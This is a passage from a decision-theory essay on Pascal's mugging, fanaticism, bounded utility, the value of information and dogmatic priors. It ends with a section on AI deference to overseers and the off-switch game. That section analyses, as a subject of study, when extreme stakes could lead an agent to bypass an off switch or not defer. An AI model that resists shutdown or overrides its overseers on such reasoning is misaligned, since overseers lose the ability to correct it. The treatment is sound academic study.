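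Karnofsky bases the prior on life experience, which is a reasonable source for its centre and width. But a lifetime of ordinary decisions is weak evidence about its tail, for the same reason that a sample cannot determine a mean without some limit on unseen payoffs.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the prior to fall in proportion to the payoff. Out of N people, only a few can each be solely responsible for what happens to all N, so the chance that any one person is in that position is at most about 1/N. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal’s Muggle*, calls this reduction in the prior a *leverage penalty*.

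If the mugger offers to save N lives and the agent then sees evidence in his favour with a Bayes factor of B, the influence of his claim is about

N × (1/N) × B = B lives.

The size of the offer cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by raising it. He can only bring better evidence.

The penalty's main drawback is that it can prevent an agent from believing true claims. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. When his listener refuses, the mugger tears open the sky. The listener still cannot believe the offer, because its prior probability was one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky sets a deliberately absurd upper limit of 10 to the power of 10²⁶ on the Bayes factor of everything a human brain could take in over a century, and even that is far too small to overcome the prior. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that fit all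 the astronomical data on dark energy. The listener has to reject these as well, because they imply that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex.

The difficulty arises only for payoffs far larger than the visible universe seems to allow. Yudkowsky estimates that if the reachable galaxies could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the penalty for being one of the early humans on whom all that life depends is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this penalty takes enough evidence to double the odds about 226 times, and he thinks looking around a room on Earth provides more than enough.

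An agent with this prior can also act sensibly on evidence for the mugger's offer without believing the offer. If the torn sky has a Bayes factor of a billion, paying the mugger is worth about a billion lives in expectation, so the listener should hand over five dollars while remaining practically certain that the offer is false. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, though better than ignoring the sky. He would prefer to conclude that his prior had been wrong. An agent that assigns something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees strong evidence for it has probably made a mistake in its reasoning, and should reconsider that reasoning instead of updating to 10⁻⁹⁰.

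Yudkowsky's mugger replies that if the listener would take the offer seriously after seeing the sky open, and nothing he could see has a Bayes factor above the limit, then by Bayes' rule he must already give the offer a probability of at least about one over that limit. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that is still an enormous expected payoff. Yudkowsky admits that refusing to pay is then incoherent, but defends it as reasonable for anyone with limited computing power, who can discover errors in their own prior only when something surprising happens.

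A leverage penalty alone is not enough to make expected utilities converge. If saving n lives has a probability of 1/n for every n, each possibility adds one life to the expected payoff, and the sum over infinitely many possibilities is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. Each hypothesis then adds about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its program, and these contributions have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorems do not apply, because the prior no longer has the computable lower bound they require.

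Hanson's argument also covers only payoffs made up of people who might have been in the agent's position. Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal himself extra days of life, but those days could not have made the decision in his place. A comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, discussed below, raises the separate problem that if a world can hold 3↑↑↑3 people who depend on one decision, it can also hold 3↑↑↑3 people making ordinary decisions much like the agent's own. Choosing for all of them at once would have stakes just as large, without anyone being in a special position.

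### Recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity

Karnofsky's adjustment and the leverage penalty change an agent's probabilities but not the way it ranks gambles. The agent would still give up any guaranteed payoff for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently larger one if a trusted referee offered it those odds. Preventing this requires a different decision rule.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every such rule has at least one of three unattractive properties:

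- *Recklessness:* essentially another name for fanaticism, which prefers a large enough finite payoff, however improbable, to any given sure one.
- *Timidity:* sometimes no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
- *Non-transitivity:* A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof generalizes the devil's trades. If a rule is not timid, a larger payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Repeating such trades brings the probability as low as we like, and by transitivity the final gamble is better than the sure payoff we started with.

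Timidity rules out trades that seem clearly good. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could change it to save 10,000 lives instead, except that one success in a hundred would save only 999. Few people would refuse. Each further change multiplies the usual number of lives saved by ten and saves one fewer life in the unlucky case. After 1,000 changes, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid rule that prefers the original rescue has to reject at least one of these changes.

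Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside, though it has defenders. An agent with cyclic preferences may have no best option, and more evidence about the probabilities would not give the agent one.

### Bounded utility

For an agent that maximises expected utility, timidity about good outcomes amounts to having an upper limit on utility. A limit restores the link between beliefs and expected payoffs and stops the adaptive mugger. If no payoff can exceed M units, then once the agent's probability is below 1/M, every promise the mugger could make is worth less than one unit in expectation. If M is 10²⁰ and the prior is one in a million, 47 observations that each halve the odds are enough to bring the probability below 1/M.

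The evidence needed therefore depends on M, and no observation can reveal what M should be, because M describes what the agent cares about. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value has an upper limit when it consists of many people's lives, because saving a person seems no less important when others are already safe. They doubt even more that it has a lower limit, because further years of misery do not seem to become less bad. This weakens the remedy against threats like the one Yudkowsky's original mugger made.

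One can accept that value is unlimited and still make utility level off, as a form of caution about risk, but the caution has to be extreme. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the agent should choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

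Bounded utility can give improbable hypotheses more influence. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show a long and happy past. A few conspiracy theories hold that earlier generations forged the records to hide terrible suffering. If the records are true, the world is already close to the upper limit on utility, so further benefits hardly count. Suppose those benefits count for a trillionth of what they would if the past had been terrible. If the probability of forgery is at least one in a million, an action that helps 1,000 people if the records are forged is worth at least as much as one that helps a billion people if they are true. Because the limit reduces the ordinary stakes, historians would need to find more evidence against the conspiracy theories to keep them from driving decisions.

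### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, instead of limiting payoffs. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who has defended the idea more recently, calls it *Nicolausian discounting*.

A probability threshold makes taming easy. In the running example, suppose the threshold is one in a billion and each clean observation halves the odds. Ten observations then bring the probability from one in a million to just below the threshold, whatever the payoff. The table compares this rule with the others by listing how many clean observations it takes before an agent that would lose 1 unit by acting decides to refrain. The prior is one in a million in every row except the last.

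| Rule | Payoff of 10¹⁵ | Payoff of 10³⁰ | Mugger names the payoff last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with no limit | 30 | 80 | No number is enough |
| Utility bounded at 10²⁰ | 30 | 47 | 47 |
| Ignore probabilities below 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prior of one divided by the payoff | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The threshold makes the agent's decisions change abruptly. With a payoff of 10¹⁵ units, acting has an expected utility of nearly 2 million units after nine observations and −1 after ten. Nothing about the tenth observation is special, and slight evidence in the other direction would immediately return the expected utility to about 2 million units.

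If an agent ignores possibilities below a probability threshold, its decisions also depend on how it groups them. Beckstead and Thomas point out that "ten years of happy life" can be treated as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as a huge number of slightly different lives that each fall below the threshold. Evidence can be divided in the same way. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of one in a million and is about to read an instrument with 10,000 equally likely readings. Each combination of the hypothesis with a particular reading has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If the threshold lies between these two probabilities, an agent that plans separately for every reading would ignore the hypothesis, while one that considers the hypothesis as a whole would not.

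Grouping matters for repeated risks too. An agent that judges each act separately would ignore a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of catastrophe every time. Over ten billion acts, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a more careful version, *tail discounting*. The agent sets aside the best and worst outcomes, up to a small threshold probability on each side, and uses them only to break ties. Splitting an outcome into many similar ones no longer matters, because the rule adds up the probability of everything at least as good or at least as bad. But creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is still no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any given sure payoff, so the agent is almost as willing to gamble on small probabilities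 as before.

These rules can also make it rational to refuse free information, which is a serious problem for an agent that hopes to solve its difficulties by investigating.

### Irrelevant facts about distant places

One striking argument for fanaticism is that its opponents must let irrelevant facts influence their decisions. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, for some numbers of lives and probabilities, a timid agent must judge that creating a trillion times as many people, with a trillion times the probability, is no better. The agent judges this way only because of what might be happening in a distant galaxy that it cannot affect.

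Wilkinson's version, in his defence of fanaticism, starts with an agent who rejects fanaticism and so does not prefer some long shot, X, to a modest sure benefit, Y. The agent's choice affects only part of the world's total value. The rest includes how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. If the agent's uncertainty about that is wide enough and has heavy enough tails, choosing X gives the total a better chance of reaching any given level than choosing Y does. This is because Y lifts the total over a level only if the total was already just below it, whereas X can lift it from very far below. Almost everyone accepts that an option with a better chance of reaching any given level is better, a principle called *stochastic dominance*. So the agent must prefer X.

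Now suppose the agent could spend years studying the Indus Valley. Whatever it learned would remove its uncertainty, and if fixed facts about the past are irrelevant, it would go back to not preferring X. So it prefers X now even though it knows that any answer would change its mind. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

Russell's 2021 paper on fanaticism shows that the fanatic has the same problem. Wilkinson's argument needs the *reflection* principle that if X would not be better than Y given any possible answer to a question, then X is not better than Y now. But if one of two independent St. Petersburg games, with payoffs in utility, always pays slightly more than the other for the same number of tosses, it is better by stochastic dominance. Its payoff will be finite, and a fanatic prefers a fresh play of the less generous game to any finite payoff. So whatever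 the more generous game turns out to pay, the fanatic will then prefer the other, and reflection implies that the more generous game is not better now. Stochastic dominance and reflection together therefore imply that fanaticism is false.

The argument about distant galaxies has a similar weakness. A natural defence of it uses the principle that we can compare two options here while ignoring whatever is the same elsewhere. Russell considers a lottery, W, that creates 2ⁿ happy people with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and two others, X and Y, that each create 2ⁿ − 1 happy people with probability 2⁻ⁿ. W is better than either. But the coin tosses can be arranged so that X here and Y in a distant galaxy always create as many people in total as two copies of W. The principle then implies that two copies of W are better than X and Y together, even though the totals are always equal.

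Neither result settles the matter. Russell also argues from a weaker form of reflection and several other assumptions that we must be fanatical about either good outcomes or bad ones. Anti-fanatics can keep the stronger principles only by giving up the idea that a large enough gain far away can always compensate for a loss here, or the idea that fixed facts about distant places are irrelevant. Wilkinson seems right that rejecting fanaticism has strange consequences, but those consequences no longer clearly support fanaticism.

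### Unbounded utility and dominance

The fanatic's trouble with St. Petersburg games extends to every reckless decision rule. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs call a gamble *improper* if it is better than every one of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless rule either allows such gambles or violates an even more basic principle, that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. They do not assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so abandoning expected utility theory would not avoid the problem.

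Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives an especially short proof of a related conflict. Suppose there is an endless list of outcomes A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each so much better than the last that the agent prefers an even chance of A₀ or the next outcome on the list to having the current one for sure. Let L be the lottery that gives

A₀ with probability ½, A₁ with probability ¼, A₂ with probability ⅛, and so on.

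Suppose we replace every prize in L with an even chance of A₀ or the next prize. The agent prefers each replacement to the original prize, so by a *dominance* principle it should prefer the new lottery. But the new lottery gives A₁ with probability ¼ (half the old probability of A₀), A₂ with probability ⅛ (half the old probability of A₁), and so on, with the remaining ½ going to A₀. This is identical to L, so the agent prefers L to itself.

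Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility, though he notes that people may not be free to choose what they value. He finds ignoring small probabilities less appealing, because that rule violates dominance even for lotteries with finitely many prizes. Mixing two lotteries can push an outcome's probability below the threshold for being ignored and reverse the agent's preference.

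Several commenters reply that the proof depends on lotteries with infinitely many prizes. An agent can have unbounded utility without contradiction if it always assigns low enough probabilities to very large payoffs, the condition Lévy's theorem requires. Christiano answers that an agent that takes unbounded payoffs seriously should give some positive probability to facing a St. Petersburg game, and any such probability makes the expected utility of its decisions infinite. The commenters have shown that unbounded utility can be consistent, but only if the agent rules out in advance a kind of gamble that is easy to describe.

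Recklessness also lets infinite payoffs dominate an agent's decisions. For any sure finite payoff and any chance of winning, however small, there is a finite payoff large enough that a reckless agent prefers the gamble. An infinite payoff with the same chance is better still, so any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite good, as in Pascal's wager.

An agent that cannot decide between recklessness and timidity might give each view some probability and maximise expected utility across them. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any positive probability for the reckless view would make such an agent reckless. Its uncertainty about decision theory would then be another source of extreme stakes, and observing the world could not reduce that uncertainty.

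## When it pays to investigate before acting

An agent that keeps to expected utility theory can at least investigate before it acts. According to a well-known theorem, it should never expect to do worse by investigating if doing so requires no sacrifice. But some agents and some extreme-stakes hypotheses violate the theorem's conditions. Even where the theorem holds, the information may be worth very little.

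### Good's theorem

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 that an agent should expect to make better decisions with more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds much the same argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey had also proved a version of the result in a note he never published.

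Let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s, and let e be the result of a free test. If the agent chooses now, its expected utility is

maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s).

If it sees the result first, its expected utility is

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s).

Only the order of the maximum and the sum over results has changed. An agent that chooses now must use one act for every possible result, while an agent that looks can use the best act for each result. Looking is therefore at least as good, and it is strictly better unless a single act is best for every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state can't lower the country's total income.

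In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains the theorem with a graph of the expected utility of the agent's best act against the probability the agent assigns to a hypothesis. A test moves the agent to one of several points on the curve. The average probability at those points equals the starting probability, because the expected posterior equals the prior. Since the curve is convex, meaning it never bends downwards, the average expected utility at those points is at least the expected utility at the starting point.

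In the running example, the curve is flat at zero up to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, where acting becomes worthwhile, and then rises in a straight line. Test results that only move the probability along that line gain nothing on average. So a test is worth something only if one of its results would lower the probability below 10⁻¹⁵, which is a billionth of the agent's starting probability.

### When free evidence does harm

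The theorem assumes that the test doesn't change what the agent is testing. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked at the last moment whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he tested it earlier by lighting it, which left it unusable.

The agent's act must not be evidence about the state either, at least if the agent follows *evidential decision theory*, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You can also take a visible $1,000. Skyrms points out that an evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside the box, because looking would lead them to take the $1,000 whatever they saw, and taking it is a sign that the box is empty.

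A less obvious condition is that the agent can tell what evidence it has. Ahmed and Salow imagine glancing at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. If the hand points to 53, someone who can only tell its position to within one place either way is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so "even" looks twice as likely as "odd", although 53 is odd. The glance favours the wrong answer wherever the hand points, so anyone who then pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the favoured answer is right will lose. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of the evidence is controversial.

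The theorem can also fail if the prior is improper (its total is infinite) or not countably additive. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with showing this in 2008. For example, suppose an agent thinks that two whole numbers, X and Y, are independent, gives every particular value of each a probability of zero, and considers either equally likely to be the larger. The agent declines a bet that wins 1 unit if Y is larger and loses 2 otherwise. But once it learns X, only finitely many values of Y are no larger than X, and their combined probability is zero. Whatever X is, the agent becomes certain that Y is larger and takes the bet. Looking at X therefore lowers its expected utility from 0 to −0.5.

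Infinite expectations cause a similar failure. Suppose an agent holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with payoffs in utility, and can give up 1 unit of utility to swap it for a ticket to an identical game. Swapping before learning the ticket's payoff would waste that unit. But an agent that learns the payoff first will always swap, because a new ticket's infinite expected utility exceeds any finite payoff, as in Russell's argument against fanaticism. De Blanc's theorems suggest that an agent with a universal prior and unbounded utility would have trouble valuing a test even without such a ticket, because the test's value is the difference between two expected utilities that may both be infinite or undefined.

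### Decision rules that reject free evidence

The proof also depends on maximising expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes a rule, defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(x) = x².

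With r(x) = x², acting in the running example is worth (10⁻⁶)² × 10¹⁵ − 1 = 999 units. Suppose the agent can first take a free test that never gives a false alarm and misses a true hypothesis 1% of the time. A negative result would reduce the hypothesis's probability to 10⁻⁸. Acting would then be worth −0.9 units, so the agent would refrain. Before the result is known, taking the test gives the agent a 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ probability of winning the reward, which is worth about 980 units. The agent would therefore give up almost 19 units to avoid the test.

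Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, traces such cases to the risk of misleading evidence. Under expected utility theory, the benefits of free evidence always make up for that risk, but a more cautious agent may not think so. Campbell-Moore and Salow report a stronger result that Peter Wakker proved in 1988. Under any rule that lets a choice between two acts depend on outcomes they share, there are cases in which the agent should avoid free evidence. An agent can avoid this problem by sticking to a plan it made beforehand, but it must then be willing to carry out an act it no longer thinks best.

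Ignoring small probabilities has the same effect. Suppose the agent ignores anything below one in a billion, and a free test misses a true hypothesis one time in 10,000. A negative result would lower the hypothesis's probability to 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the threshold, so the agent would not act. If it judges each plan in advance by the plan's total chance of winning the reward, it should refuse the test, because taking it would lose about 100,000 units in expectation and save about 1.

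Evidence can also harm agents whose probabilities are imprecise. Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* discusses *dilation*, where new information widens a range of probabilities. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and tells the agent only whether they match. If they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's unknown probability of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is just as wide if they don't match. Suppose the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility and can bet on the fair coin, winning 2 units on heads and losing 1 on tails. Before hearing whether the coins match, it values the bet at 0.5 units and accepts, but after hearing either answer it refuses.

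Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails under the plausible existing rules for imprecise probabilities. They prefer rules that merely permit avoiding free evidence over rules that require avoiding it. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, instead values complete plans, which the agent chooses before the evidence arrives. Ignoring the evidence is always one of the plans, so the value of information can't be negative, but the agent has to follow the chosen plan once it has the evidence.

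An ordinary expected utility maximiser with finite expectations doesn't refuse free tests, though it may have little reason to seek them out.

### What a test is worth in the running example

The expected value of perfect information is the expected utility of choosing after learning the truth, minus that of the best choice now. In the running example, this is

(10⁹ − 10⁻⁶) − (10⁹ − 1) ≈ 1 unit.

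The agent would act even without a test, so it already gets the reward if the hypothesis is true. A test can only save it the 1 unit it would lose by acting if the hypothesis is false. The agent would therefore give up no more than 1 unit to find out whether the promise is genuine, however large the promised payoff.

A real test is worth less than a perfect one. If a test misses a true hypothesis with probability β and never gives a false alarm, an agent that refrains from acting after a negative result saves about 1 unit but gives up β × 10⁹ units in expectation. The test is worth the saving minus the expected loss, or nothing if the loss is larger.

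| Chance of missing a true hypothesis | Influence after a negative result | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 0 |
| One in a billion | 1 | 0 |
| One in 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| One in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

The agent would ignore the result of a test with an error rate of one in a million, even though such a test would be exceptionally good by scientific standards. False alarms matter much less than missing a true hypothesis. A test that never missed a true hypothesis would still be worth half a unit if it gave a positive result for half of all false ones.

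Small pieces of evidence may be valuable together even if each is worth nothing alone. In the signal example, where each clean observation halves the odds, 29 observations are worth nothing because the agent would still act after all of them, but 30 are worth 0.07 units and 35 are worth 0.97. An agent that evaluated observations one at a time would never make the first. Even an agent that plans ahead should investigate only if it sacrifices less than about 0.028 units per observation.

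Delay can easily cancel the benefit of investigating. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the offer will lapse while the agent investigates, the agent loses 10⁻⁹ × 10⁹ = 1 unit in expectation, which is all that a perfect test could save. Bostrom's mugger was hurrying to an appointment, so the risk was far higher. An agent that discounts future payoffs by 1% a year also loses 1 unit if the reward is postponed by about three seconds. So Pascal would probably have handed over his wallet even if he'd had time to make enquiries, because by his own reckoning they weren't worth the wait.

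In the mirror case, the agent refrains unless it finds good evidence that acting is safe. A perfect test is again worth about 1 unit, since it lets the agent collect the ordinary benefit. But here a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the opportunity reduces the expected value by only a billionth of a unit, so waiting is worthwhile if the test is safe. If the test has even a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of causing the catastrophe, that risk cancels its value.

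Information is worth more if the agent can reuse it. If one answer settles a million decisions like the one in the running example, a perfect test is worth up to a million units. A government or an insurer might therefore reasonably investigate a claim that an individual should not. The test's value depends on how many ordinary costs the answer could save, and the size of the promised payoff still adds nothing.

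### Two hypotheses that recommend different acts

Information becomes far more valuable when two extreme-stakes hypotheses favor different acts. Suppose an agent can do A or B but not both. Under one hypothesis, doing A yields 10¹⁵ units. Under another, doing B yields the same amount. Each hypothesis has a probability of one in a million. Whichever act the agent chooses now, the expected value is 10⁹ units. If the agent could learn the truth first, the expected value would be 2 × 10⁹ units. Perfect information is therefore worth 10⁹ units, compared with 1 unit in the running example.

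Here the agent starts exactly at the kink in Skyrms's curve, so even very weak evidence can change its choice. Suppose that, when one of the hypotheses is true, a test identifies it with probability a. The test is then worth (2a − 1) × 10⁹ units. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth 200 million units, and one that is right 50.05% of the time is still worth a million. An agent with a million units of ordinary resources would spend them all on the weaker test.

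The agent assigns a 99.9998% probability to finding that both hypotheses are false. But both promise magic, so most evidence against one is also evidence against the other. If an investigation lowers both probabilities to 10⁻¹², each hypothesis still has an influence of 1,000 units, and a perfect answer is worth another 1,000. The agent therefore has reason to keep investigating until it has tamed both hypotheses, which it can never do if their untestable parts are probable enough.

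Hájek and Jackson describe a counterpart who rewards Pascal for refusing the mugger. This creates a problem because, even if the mugger's and the counterpart's influences on Pascal's decision cancel, any clue about which of them is more probable is enormously valuable to him. He could save his wallet from the mugger and then spend far more on research.

If two rival hypotheses are not equally influential, perfect information is worth roughly the influence of the weaker one. With influences of 10⁹ and 10⁸, it is worth 10⁸ units, and a test is useful only if some possible result favours the weaker hypothesis by a Bayes factor of more than 10.

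All these figures depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Iskandar recommends calculating the value of information for every probability that the existing evidence allows. If the probability in the running example could be anything from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶, perfect information is worth between 0.001 and 1 unit, with the highest value at about 10⁻¹⁵, where the agent is undecided. With two equally probable rivals, the same range gives values from 0.001 to a billion units. So we can say with some confidence that a single promise isn't worth much investigation, but we can say almost nothing about how much investigation a pair of rivals is worth.

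### Irreversible choices

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and later evidence might favour preserving it. They showed that even a planner who is neutral about risk should count the loss of flexibility against developing now. Preserving the area has an *option value*, because the planner can still develop it later.

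Option value can justify waiting even after the agent has tamed a threat. Suppose that in the mirror case the probability of catastrophe is only 10⁻¹⁶, so its influence is 0.1 units. Acting now has an expected utility of 0.9, which is better than never acting. But if the agent will soon learn the truth without losing any utility to get it, waiting has an expected utility of almost 1, before counting any loss from the delay. The agent should wait if the delay reduces expected utility by less than 0.1 units.

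Keeping options open sometimes requires acting, although people often use option value to argue for caution. In the running example, the agent can replace the unit it pays but can't bring back an offer that has lapsed. Refusing is the irreversible mistake, so the mugger could cite option value as a reason to pay him now.

The prospect of learning later doesn't always justify more caution today, either. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich modelled people who consume something that may turn out to be harmful. Better information in the future makes it useful to keep options open, but it also reduces the risk people need to guard against now. With constant relative risk aversion, expecting better information makes people consume less today if their risk aversion is below 1, and more if it is above 1. In a different model, Kelly and Tan's climate planner, whose risk aversion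 was also above 1, took fewer precautions when it expected to learn.

### Hypotheses that punish their own testing

So far, the agent has needed only effort or time to test a hypothesis. But a hypothesis can also predict that testing it will lead to disaster. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such a hypothesis can stop AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, from ever learning that it should behave differently.

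Their construction starts with any policy π that a computer can follow and any universal mixture ξ, which combines the predictions of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent's new prior is

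ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, because it gives every computable environment some probability.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation changes the odds between them. The agent continues to assign probability 1/(1 + ε) to ν and ε/(1 + ε) to ξ. Departing from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). If following π is worth more than ε, the agent will follow it.

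If ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, so it will keep following π when π is worth 0.02, even if another policy would earn it 1. It leaves π only if it comes to expect almost nothing from it, since it then has little to lose. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a *dogmatic prior* because π can be any ideology. An agent dogmatic about correctly predicting every third bit of a sequence would get a third of the bits right, worse than random guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem by pairing every environment with a copy that behaves identically until the agent departs from π, then sends it to hell.

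Because its rewards are bounded, the dogmatic agent has to consider hell very probable before the threat deters it. With larger stakes, a threat that is almost certainly false is enough. Suppose that, under a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, anyone who tests it will lose 10¹⁵ units. Testing then has an expected loss of 10⁹ units, so an agent that could save only 1 unit by knowing the truth will never do it. Without a test, the hypothesis predicts the same observations as its rivals, so its probability stays at one in a million. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only free tests and the agent believes this one carries a large expected loss, a belief that the test itself would correct.

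A sensible prior may also contain hypotheses that punish the agent for failing to test, but these cancel the threat only if the balance is almost exact, as with rival muggers. If a slight imbalance counts against testing, the agent never gets the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages behind their bad priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

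### Giving up on the better option

Agents with reasonable priors can also stop learning too soon. In a bandit problem, an agent that values early payoffs more than late ones may do best to abandon an option after a run of bad luck. It then stops seeing that option's payoffs, so it never discovers its mistake. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop that experiments optimally with its prices can settle permanently on the wrong price.

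For example, suppose one option always gives 0.5 units. The other gives 1 unit either 60% or 40% of the time, and the agent thinks these equally likely. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% a round, its best strategy is to try the uncertain option until it has seen six more failures than successes, then switch permanently to the first. If the uncertain option is actually better, the chance that the agent abandons it is (0.4/0.6)⁶, or about 9%. If the agent discounts by 10% a round, it should switch after two more failures than successes, and the chance rises to 44%.

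Patience reduces this kind of mistake but makes a dogmatic agent's problem worse, because the more an agent cares about the future, the more it fears endless punishment. Leike and Hutter note that the threat of endless punishment can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and that such an agent succeeds in simple prediction tasks.

It also matters whether the extreme-stakes hypothesis predicts a huge gain or a huge loss. An agent that believes an option might gain it 10¹⁵ units will keep trying it. Each disappointing trial is evidence against the hypothesis, so a false one can lose its influence, though the agent may waste a great deal of effort first. If the agent instead believes the option might lose it 10¹⁵ units, it stays away and learns nothing from its own experience, so a false hypothesis can last indefinitely.

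One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that does this by adding periods of exploration. In every computable environment, the average gap between the value of its policy and the best value still available to it goes to zero. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap, where rewards are low but nothing it does could raise them. BayesExp must also take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

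Exploration is much safer if the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike and Hutter note that in one class of environments where every state remains reachable, a sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent learns to act optimally. But if a hypothesis about an irreversible catastrophe is true, the agent is not in such an environment. The agent can't safely test that hypothesis by experiment. Unless it has evidence from another source, such as a mentor who already knows what the untried act does, it must either accept the risk or leave the hypothesis untested.

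## Deferring to an overseer and asking for help

An agent that cannot safely test a hypothesis may be able to rely on someone else's judgement. An overseer could stop it before it acts, or a mentor could show it what to do. When the stakes are ordinary, an agent often has good reason to accept such help, even from people who are sometimes wrong. Extreme stakes weaken that reason, because the expected harm from one rare mistake by the overseer can outweigh the expected benefit of all her correct decisions.

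### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that its human overseer can switch off. The robot wants whatever is best for the overseer but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an act whose utility to her is U. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the act and letting her allow it or switch the robot off.

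If the overseer knows U and decides rationally, she allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring then yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so the robot's gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, the gain is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value, with the overseer's decision as the information.

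*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot assistant is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel, and it treats any utility between −40 and 60 for the booking as equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If the robot asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking has an expected utility of 18.

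Deferring can benefit the robot only if the overseer's decision depends on U. If lightning were as likely to disable the robot during a good act as during a bad one, the robot's expected utility from exposing itself to lightning would be a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

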